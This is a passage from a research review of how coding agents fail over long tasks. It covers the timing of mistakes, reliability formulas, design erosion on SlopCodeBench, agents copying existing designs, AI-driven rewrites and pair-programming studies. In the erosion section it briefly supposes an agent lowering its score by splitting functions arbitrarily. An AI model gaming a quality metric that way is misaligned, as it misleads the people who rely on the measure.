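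Even so, the restart experiments support the claim that runs go wrong early. The largest drop came 28% of the way through the run in the median case, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step where it happened was usually unremarkable, most often reading a file. This may explain why monitoring is difficult, since a run that has just gone wrong looks much like one that hasn't.

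Shen and colleagues also measured a point of no return, after which the agent's chance of success stayed below 15% with high statistical confidence. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop, which is longer than the one step in Zhao and colleagues' study but still short for runs that typically lasted nearly 60 steps. The sample is small because the method works only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and only 21 of the 150 tasks qualified.

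### Other tasks and newer models

Rahman and colleagues found a median first mistake at step 7 on Terminal-Bench, exactly matching the early timing Zhao and colleagues reported. This is not independent confirmation, because both groups drew many of their runs from the same public collection.

In their SWE-bench results, by contrast, the median first mistake came at step 14, in failed runs with a median length of only 23 steps. The labelling rules probably explain some of the delay. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, so reading a file didn't count. Shen and colleagues found that most of the largest drops came at these reading steps. If an agent settles on a wrong diagnosis at step 5 but first writes it into the code at step 14, the two methods would date the same error nine steps apart.

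Recovery varied even more. In runs where a first mistake was marked, agents still solved 72% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 19% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software projects usually have tests that expose an error and confirm its fix. Zhao and colleagues' bleak figures on recovery may therefore apply less to projects with good tests.

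Stronger models might also go wrong later. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorted failed SWE-bench runs by the earliest stage the agent got wrong. A small model, Nemotron-3 30B, didn't find the right file in more than half of its failed runs. In their failed runs, two larger models mostly reached the right lines and then wrote a bad patch. However, when Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a much weaker model, which solved 34% of the tasks instead of 68%, the largest drop came at almost the same point (27% of the way through). A bad patch may also have an early cause, because an agent can find the right lines and still misunderstand what is wrong with them. None of these timing results for coding tasks comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

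### How final is lock-in?

Lock-in and the point of no return both describe an agent that gets no help, and an outside challenge can still work afterward. Wang and colleagues replayed failed runs with corrected claims in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. All of these runs had already reached lock-in by Zhao and colleagues' definition, yet the agents usually fixed the linked defect, as the previous section described. The two newest models, both from the second half of 2026, fixed it in all 74 of their replays.

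Completing the whole task was harder. Only 21 of the 182 corrections led to a patch that passed every test, and the rest often failed because the patch had other defects. The people who wrote the corrections had also seen the failed tests and already worked out a repair, whereas a developer who challenges an agent during a run has to find the false claim first.

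## How the cost of one accepted error grows with the number of steps

An agent has more chances to make a mistake in a longer run, and each mistake can affect more later steps. The arithmetic below separates these two effects using hypothetical inputs.

### Independent errors

Suppose a run needs n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that errors at different steps are independent and that a single error ruins the run. Then:

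chance of success = p^n

With p = 0.98 and n = 50, this comes to about 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest run an agent can finish with a chosen chance of success s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 98% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps. At 99% this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can finish at the same odds, so an improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test can matter a great deal in a long job.

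### Errors that the agent repairs

Coding agents do survive some of their errors. If the agent catches and repairs 70% of them before they do any harm, only 0.6% of steps are fatal instead of 2%:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.3)^50 = 0.994^50 ≈ 0.74

The same run now succeeds about 74% of the time. This figure assumes that every error is equally easy to catch and that repairs don't introduce new errors.

The repair rate is hard to measure. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, but that is a share of runs, not errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) gives a closer estimate. In runs with more than one error, agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of the later errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some.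 Partial recovery was therefore no better than none, as one would expect if a single unrepaired error is usually enough to make a run fail. Harder tasks could also produce both more unrepaired errors and more failures.

The repair rate can be far lower. Agents in *FeatureArc* seldom noticed their own earlier failures, and the counts that Wang and colleagues report imply a repair rate of roughly 3.5%. At that rate, the 50-step run succeeds 38% of the time, barely better than with no repair. However, these errors had already survived a whole stage, so the rate excludes the easy ones.

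An error may also stay in a run for a while before it does damage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues model this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. Survival depends on whether repair comes before failure, and the odds of that are 25 to 5, or 83%. An agent that is slow to catch errors can therefore still do well if the errors are also slow to cause harm.

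### One premise under many steps

So far the errors have been independent, but an accepted bad suggestion can affect many steps at once. Suppose 12 steps rely on one premise, which is wrong with probability 0.1. The expected number of bad steps is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, exactly as it would be for 12 independent steps with a 10% error rate each. The outcomes are very different:

| | Independent errors | Shared premise |
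|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bad steps | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of no bad step | 0.9^12 ≈ 28% | 90% |
| Chance that all 12 are bad | one in a trillion | 10% |

When all 12 steps share a premise, a perfect run is much more likely, but if the premise is wrong, every step fails. A developer who has seen nine good runs may reasonably trust the agent and then lose a day's work on the tenth.

Real runs presumably contain both kinds of error. If each of the 12 steps also has its own 2% chance of going wrong, the run is free of errors with probability 0.9 × 0.98^12, or 71%. The overall error rate per step is then 11.8%, so p^n would predict 0.882^12, or 22%. The formula underestimates the chance of success when errors share a cause, and it doesn't show how large the failures are.

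### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose each of the 12 steps takes ten minutes to redo. If the developer discovers the wrong premise at the end, the rework takes 120 minutes. If a check exposes it after the first step, the rework takes ten, so the check saves 110 minutes. A check is worth making if its cost c satisfies:

c < (chance of error) × (chance of detection) × (rework saved)

With a 10% chance of error and a 60% chance of detection, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.1 × 0.6 × 110 = 6.6 minutes. Running one line of Python to see how 1.005 rounds meets that limit, but a half-hour design meeting doesn't.

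False alarms reduce the limit. If the check flags 10% of sound premises and each flag takes 15 minutes to dismiss, the expected waste is 0.9 × 0.1 × 15 = 1.35 minutes, which leaves 5.25 minutes. A check that flags everything would catch every error but still lose time, because it would waste an expected 13.5 minutes on false alarms and save only 11.

Delaying the check also lowers the limit. After six steps, the same check can save only 60 minutes, so it is worth 3.6 minutes. There may be more code to test by then, but even a 90% chance of detection would raise its value to only 5.4 minutes, still less than at the start.

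The chance of detection depends on how plausible the error looks. In experiments with faulty tools that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. An invoice that is one cent short belongs in the second group. With the other numbers unchanged, a check is worth ten minutes at a 91% detection rate and 6.5 minutes at 59%.

A second check is usually worth less than the first. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that the premise is wrong falls from 10% to about 4.3%, so a second, independent check with the same detection rate is worth 2.8 minutes. However many tests it runs, a second check is worth nothing if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the first.

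This calculation assumes that someone would eventually find the error anyway and that the only loss is rework. If the service would otherwise send out wrong bills, the calculation should also include the cost of those bills, which could easily exceed the cost of the programming.

### Does success fall at a constant rate?

METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared agents' success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, with minutes measured in human working time. Each agent then has a half-life T, the length of task it completes half the time:

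chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

This is the same p^n formula, with the number of minutes a task takes a human in place of the number of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time completes two-hour tasks 25% of the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

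The formula predicts that the task length an agent can manage 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. METR found that it was a quarter to a sixth, so agents did worse on shorter tasks than a constant hazard implies. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the hazard change:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k = 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones and about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, doubling the length of a task that the agent completes half the time lowers its success rate to 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

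Ord may have given up the constant hazard too soon. Suppose half of all tasks have a 90% chance of success per hour of work and the other half have a 10% chance. The average success rate is 50% for one-hour tasks and (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41% for two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task.

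Repeated attempts at the same task help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Ruiqi Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that the hazard falls. The hazard seemed to rise for several of the strongest models, but in the newer of METR's two data sets that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

Even this analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Ruiqi Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Neither model was working as a coding agent, but large projects also give an agent more material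 to process, so an error rate measured on small projects could underestimate the rate on large ones.

The results of other tests of the formula depend heavily on how researchers measure length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that success falls faster than p^n predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of their short tasks. If the long tasks are treated as four times as long, the formula predicts 33% success on them, but the model solved 22.2%. However, the short tasks take a person at most five minutes and the long ones at least 30, so the long tasks are at least six times as long. The prediction is then 19% or lower, and the model did slightly better than that. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline and found that p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, a strong model was nearly perfect up to some length,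 and then its success rate dropped sharply. The formula seems to summarize many success curves fairly well, but a good fit is weak evidence of what happens inside a run.

### Do errors cause more errors?

The independence assumption also fails if one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models did not need to plan or use outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

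To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each new addition on its own, so a wrong earlier total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

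Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current coding agents also reason first, so they are probably less vulnerable too. However, the Qwen3 models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and a coding agent can't ignore its earlier code when it has to build on it.

Small models show a similar effect in programming. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were less likely to succeed when shown their own failed program than when simply asked again. When shown the failed program, they tended to produce something close to it. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the much larger models that developers use.

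Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for the same pattern in about 7,000 runs by 22 models on office and technical tasks. Lee counted a tool call as off-path if most successful runs of that task didn't use the tool. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. But an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent that opens an unusual program will naturally use it several times in a row. Lee also found that successful and failed runs of the same task differed clearly only in the last quarter, and concluded that failure builds up gradually. The measure covers only which tools the agent used, so it would miss an agent that opened the right file early but misunderstood it.

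### Are late fixes more expensive?

The value of an early check depends on how much rework it saves. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) reported that the cost of fixing an error rose up to a hundredfold before delivery in large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, but much less in small projects. The curve for large projects is largely why software engineers have long believed that early checks save an enormous amount of rework.

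Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of the effect to Boehm's book or related work, and often could no longer obtain the original data. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their working time by the minute. For errors introduced in the requirements, the time per fix was:

| Where the team removed the error | Median (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
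|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the phases compared, the only significant difference was a threefold rise for errors made in planning and found in unit testing. The table shows a possible rise in the last two phases, and with as few as 30 errors in some groups, the tests could have missed a real doubling. But no increase in the data was close to a hundredfold.

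Both findings could be right about different projects. Boehm's steep curve came from large systems in the era of punched cards, while the median project in the newer study had six people and lasted two months. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and methods make old code easier to change. All of their projects used the Team Software Process, a method built around early reviews. The employer of two of the four researchers had developed it. Their data end at delivery, before errors start to affect customers and their records.

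The way the teams counted defects may matter even more when the error is a bad premise. They logged a defect for any change needed to make finished work correct, and the study divided the time spent by the number of defects. If a wrong column type requires 12 corrections of ten minutes each, a team could log 12 ordinary defects. The time per defect would still be ten minutes, even though the original mistake took two hours to fix. The study is therefore good evidence that a typical late fix isn't especially slow, but it can't rule out that a few errors take much longer to fix because a lot of other work depends on them.

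Those few errors can decide whether a check is worthwhile. The median requirements error took 11 minutes longer to fix in system testing than in review. With the same chances of error and detection as before, a check would save an average of only 40 seconds for errors like that. For an error at the 90th percentile, which took 84 minutes longer to fix, the average saving would be five minutes. Developers will therefore gain more from checking the two or three premises that most of a plan relies on than from checking every line equally.

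## How early design choices burden later code

Unlike a bug, which a good enough test can catch, a poor design choice can pass every test and still make the next change harder. Suppose an agent keeps all of an application's settings in one global object. The program works for one customer, but when a second customer needs different settings, the developer has to change every function that reads the object. No earlier test could have caught this, because the program met its specification.

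The floating-point column in the invoicing service is both a bug and a design problem, because it produces wrong bills and most of the service depends on it.

Working code with a questionable design seems to be common. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two success rates for each model: a basic rate, which leaves out design quality, and a "tasteful" rate, which includes a judge's score for it. GPT-5.5 had a basic rate of 56.8% but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate (46.5%) but a higher tasteful rate (29.1%). The judge can only predict whether a design will hold up, and testing that prediction requires making the next change to the code.

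### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first stage, then extends its existing code to meet a new specification at each later stage.

The specifications describe only what a user would see, such as commands, inputs and outputs. The agent decides how to divide the program into files and functions, and it never sees the tests or their results. It starts each stage in a new conversation, so it inherits its earlier decisions only through the code. In *FeatureArc*, by contrast, agents kept one conversation throughout, and the specifications named the functions the agents had to provide.

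One of the problems is to build a code-search tool. At stage 1, it searches Python files for exact text or for matches to a regular expression, a pattern that describes text. Stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++, stage 3 adds searches based on code structure, stage 4 adds automatic fixes, and stage 5 adds Go, Rust and Java.

Suppose that at stage 1 the agent writes a search function that opens only files ending in `.py` and labels every match "python". This passes every test. Stage 2 adds nine file extensions and rules that apply to only some languages, so the agent has to rework the file scan, the rule check and the output. If it adds `if` statements in all three places, it will have to return to each of them at stage 5. A small table matching `.py` to "python" would have avoided much of this, because the agent could have started both later stages by adding rows.

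In stage 3, a rule such as `print($X)` has to match a call to `print` with any single piece of code inside the brackets, including `print(len(names))`. Ordinary regular expressions can't reliably match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so the tool needs a parser, which works out the structure of code. An agent that built everything around plain text may have to replace most of the program.

Text search was a defensible choice at stage 1, though, because the specification asked for it and a parser would have been wasted effort if the project had stopped there. Hard-coding `.py` is harder to excuse. A table takes only a line or two, and the first specification already had a `languages` field, a fairly strong hint that more languages would follow even though "python" was the only permitted value. A developer who knows that Java support is coming can help a lot by mentioning it at the start.

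In a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. Each function then has a mass:

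mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For an invented version of the search tool, the figures might be:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_matches` | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| `load_rules` | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| `main` | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| `print_match` | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Only `find_matches` is above the cutoff, so erosion is 200 / 270, or about 0.74. If the agent split `find_matches` into four functions with a CC of 5 or 6 each, erosion would fall to zero, even though the program would have the same number of branches. This is partly intended, since four short functions are usually easier to change than one long one. But an agent could also lower its score by splitting functions at arbitrary places.

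Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or that duplicate other code. One such pattern is storing a result in a variable only to use it once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 70 / 200 = 0.35.

### What happened to the code

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 strictly solved the most stages, 14.8%. A stage counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones. The scores are low partly because many hidden tests cover edge cases. On the core tests alone, which check behaviour that the specification states or shows, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 67.3% of stages.

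Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 to 23.7. Programs naturally gain functions of every kind as they grow, but the average CC of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool called `forge` in eight stages. Its `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard library. By the last stage, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for `--role x` and one for `--role=x`.

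For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

The averages differ a lot, and only 18 of the 473 human repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The direction of change differs less, especially for verbosity, which also rose in most human projects. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step for agents, but each agent step is a stage that adds a whole feature, while each human step is a commit that may change one line. The projects also differ in kind. People chose to keep maintaining the human projects, many of which are libraries, while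 the agents mostly wrote new command-line tools and small servers, which need many branches to handle input. A fairer comparison would have developers work through the same 36 problems.

### Mistakes that persist into later stages

The isolated solve rate ignores the tests from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 solved 55 of the 196 stages (28.1%) by this measure, almost twice its strict rate. In 26 of those 55, something from an earlier stage didn't work, so the model strictly solved only 29.

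The agent could have broken the older feature while adding the new one, or built the older feature incorrectly and never repaired it. The two rates can't separate these cases, but results from *FeatureArc* point to the second. Wang and colleagues found that when every stage had passed its tests for new behaviour, the finished feature failed in only 7.3% of runs, so agents seldom broke working code. Agents also seldom repaired faulty code, as only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a feature that passed all the final tests.

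The 26 stages probably come from fewer than 26 mistakes, since one unrepaired error at stage 2 of an eight-stage problem also spoils the six stages after it. These failures are also in behaviour that a test can catch, so the gap is good evidence that bugs persist in later stages but little evidence about designs that pass every test.

### Does poor structure make the next change harder?

The cost of a stage rose 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end. An appendix to the paper suggests that the program's size matters more to this rise than its worsening structure. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018) and only a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). A longer program costs more to read and extend even if it is well designed.

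These correlations don't rule out harm from bad design, because erosion captures only one kind of design problem. It would miss a hard-coded `.py` in a short, simple function, for example. Still, SlopCodeBench provides strong evidence that agents' code gets messier but only weak evidence that the mess makes them perform worse. Researchers could measure the harm directly by having agents add the same feature to two versions of a program that behave identically, one well structured and one not.

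The prompt experiments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that erosion causes most of the damage. The researchers gave three OpenAI models an "anti-slop" prompt with instructions to avoid oversized functions, long chains of `if` statements and similar habits. A second prompt contained instructions to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

Averaged over all stages, the anti-slop prompt reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives the initial improvement as "up to a third", which fits the verbosity results but understates the erosion results. Another passage gives 62.3% for initial erosion, which presumably covers only the first stage. The code then kept getting worse at about the same rate as without the prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with.

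The cleaner code wasn't more correct. The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt, and the prompts raised the cost per stage by about 12%. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from the specification. But if erosion were the main obstacle to later stages, halving it should have helped.

### Newer models

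Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models from later in 2026. The setting in brackets is how much reasoning the model was allowed:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
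| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best strict rate rose by only 1.5 points, or three stages, and the gap between strict and isolated rates is as wide as before. GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average human repository, but every model in the table had much higher erosion than the human average of 0.34. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote tidier code at about four times the cost, but solved slightly fewer stages. The leaderboard gives only averages over all stages, so we can't tell from it whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one stage to the next.

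### Designs that someone else chose

In SlopCodeBench, the agents chose every design themselves, so the benchmark shows what happens once a design is in the code, but not how often agents accept bad design advice.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied designs that came from someone else. They built a small web service with six endpoints, the addresses that other programs send requests to, and asked agents to add another. The experiment covered six design choices, such as whether to send an identifier as the number 1 or the text "1", and the hidden tests accepted either option. When the researchers removed the existing endpoints, four agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing endpoint used the opposite option, the agents copied the existing code instead, also in 359 of 360 runs.

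This is the clearest evidence here that a design spreads through code alone, even to an agent that would have chosen differently. However, the agents had instructions to follow the existing conventions, which most developers want. The options were also harmless, so the result doesn't show that agents would copy a damaging design as readily.

A written rule could stop the copying. When the instructions named the new option and gave it precedence over the existing code, agents used it and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs. An example of the new style without a rule worked in 38 of 60. Without either, no agent switched. A developer who spots a bad design can keep it out of new code with a sentence or two, but this doesn't change the old code. In the invoicing service, a rule to use decimals in new code would leave two kinds of number in the same program, with a conversion wherever they are used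 together.

### The case for rewriting

Boehm's steep cost curve comes from a time when people had to make every late change by hand. If agents can rewrite a whole program in days, a team can perhaps accept a doubtful design and replace it when it starts to cause trouble.

Some teams already treat the choice of framework as reversible. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, describes a company that used agents to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework for building both from shared code. The company told him it could just port the apps back if the decision turned out to be wrong. He also quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so."

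Hashimoto was talking about Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the rewrite cost about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun and whose project belongs to Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

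Speed also removes an old reason why rewrites fail. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how a nine-month estimate could grow to more than two years because developers kept adding features to the old version, which then had to be added to the new one. An 11-day rewrite leaves little time for the old version to change.

One engineer directing agents reversed one of Bun's earliest decisions, its choice of language, in under two weeks. This is a strong reason not to treat early design choices as permanent. But the team deliberately kept Bun's architecture, and it could check the new version against the old one. Bun's test suite had more than a million assertions and was written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for both versions. Reviewing agents also compared the new code with the Zig original.

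A check that treats the old behaviour as correct also preserves old mistakes. When agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust, they copied an off-by-one error. They also set a placeholder value that lowered the maximum number of stored filenames from about 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, which exposed the old error and made Bun crash. The crash was one of 19 known regressions in the port, which had passed every test.

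Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version, including memory leaks and crashes, that are gone from the Rust rewrite. Rust cleans up memory automatically in places where Zig programmers have to remember to do it, and the team kept improving the code after the port. A rewrite can therefore remove mistakes that the new language prevents or that someone looks for, but not mistakes that the specification or the tests treat as correct.

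Suppose an agent ports the invoicing service to Rust. If it keeps the floating-point numbers, the $51.03 bill still passes, because the tests allow an error of one cent. If it switches to decimals, the correct bill of $51.04 also passes, but a reviewer who compares the new bills with the old ones would report it as a regression. The company with the React Native apps could have the same problem if it ports them back after a year of new features, because it will have to check the result against the React Native versions, including any bugs they contain.

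Rewriting works much better for an internal problem, such as the file types hard-coded into the search tool, because the behaviour should stay the same. Someone still has to notice that the design needs replacing. The agents in SlopCodeBench were free to restructure their programs at any stage, but mostly added to what was there. Asking for a general clean-up may not help much, since when Jiang and colleagues told agents to keep refactoring, the agents went on editing long after the code had stopped improving. A team that plans to rely on rewrites should say which part of the design is causing trouble and have tests that don't depend on that part.

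## What pair programming research shows about challenging a partner

In pair programming, two developers work on the same code at one computer, so one of them can notice a bad idea and object before anything depends on it. *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles* (2025) quotes the most-cited definition, in which "two programmers jointly produce one artifact", such as a design or a piece of code.

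Textbooks usually describe two roles, which the partners swap from time to time. The driver types, and the navigator watches, comments and thinks ahead. Laurie Williams and Robert Kessler, who wrote a 2003 book on pair programming, say the navigator looks for "tactical and strategic defects". A tactical defect might be a typing mistake or a call to the wrong function, while a strategic defect is a design that won't do the job, such as storing money as floating-point numbers. A second person may also reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

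### Do pairs write better code?

Early reports were dramatic. Bryant, Romero and du Boulay, in *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, cite a commercial project whose error rate was a thousand times lower than that of similar projects. Controlled experiments show much smaller benefits. Hannay, Dybå and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined 18 experiments, 13 of which used only students. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

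g = (average for pairs − average for individuals) / standard deviation

In this table, positive numbers favour pairs:

| Outcome | Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the code | 14 | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.60 |
| Time to finish | 11 | 0.54 | 0.13 to 0.94 |
| Total hours worked by everyone | 11 | −0.52 | −1.18 to 0.13 |

Most experiments measured quality by the number of tests passed or correct solutions. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (g) of 0.33 means the average pair did better than about 63% of people working alone.

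Even this estimate may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. When Hannay and colleagues corrected for this by adding six presumed missing studies, the effect on quality fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.37. Another version of the correction added no studies and left the effect at 0.33. The original estimate also depends more on one student experiment from 2000 than on any other. Bryant and colleagues point out that its participants could choose whether to pair, and stronger students may have been more likely to do so. The average benefit is therefore probably small and could be close to zero.

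Results also differ widely from the average depending on the task and the people. In *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues, 2007), 295 professional Java consultants each spent a day modifying small programs with either a simple or a more complex design. Of these, 99 worked alone and the rest worked in 98 pairs. Overall, pairs took 8% less time than individuals and produced 7% more correct solutions, but used 84% more working hours. Arisholm and colleagues concluded that pairing brought no general gain in speed or correctness.

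The table below shows results by experience, using the success rates that Hannay and colleagues report for individuals and the percentage changes they report for pairs. The middle column is a calculated benchmark, the chance that at least one of two people working separately would succeed, which is 1 − (1 − p)² if each succeeds with probability p.

| Experience and design | One person alone | At least one of two working separately | A pair |
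|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, simple | 63% | 86% | 83% |
| Junior, complex | 34% | 56% | 85% |
| Intermediate, simple | 87% | 98% | 62% |
| Intermediate, complex | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| Senior, simple | 86% | 98% | 75% |
| Senior, complex | 81% | 96% | 79% |

On the complex design, junior pairs did much better than two juniors working separately would have done, so collaboration seems to have helped. Senior pairs did worse than two seniors working separately would have done on both designs. In some of the failed senior pairs, one partner could probably have solved the problem alone, but either didn't speak up or didn't persuade the other. The partners may also have distracted each other.

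These comparisons are rough because each row has only about 16 pairs. The individuals and the pairs also took part in separate months-long series of sessions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. And two people who work separately still have to find out which of their solutions is correct.

None of these experiments counted objections. A junior pair might succeed because one partner catches the other's mistakes, because the two know different things, or because explaining an idea aloud exposes its flaws. Hannay and colleagues cite several studies that attribute the benefit to how much partners talk. Bryant and colleagues mention reports that explaining a problem to a cardboard cut-out of a famous programmer helps, even though the cut-out can't object.

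A partner's presence can also make people check less. In a 2005 experiment, Vanhanen and Lassenius had three teams of pairs and two teams of individuals carry out the same 400-hour project. The pair teams wrote code with fewer defects but tested the finished system less carefully, so they delivered it with more defects. Five teams are too few to establish a general effect, but people can easily get into the habit of assuming a partner has caught the mistakes.

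### What navigators actually do

Bryant and colleagues tested whether navigators are mainly reviewers, who should often point out spelling and syntax errors, or mainly strategists, who should talk about the overall design while the driver talks about details. They studied 24 hours of conversation between professional programmers at four companies. The programmers all had at least six months' experience of pairing. The researchers sorted the sentences by level of detail, from single characters of code up to the customer's problem.

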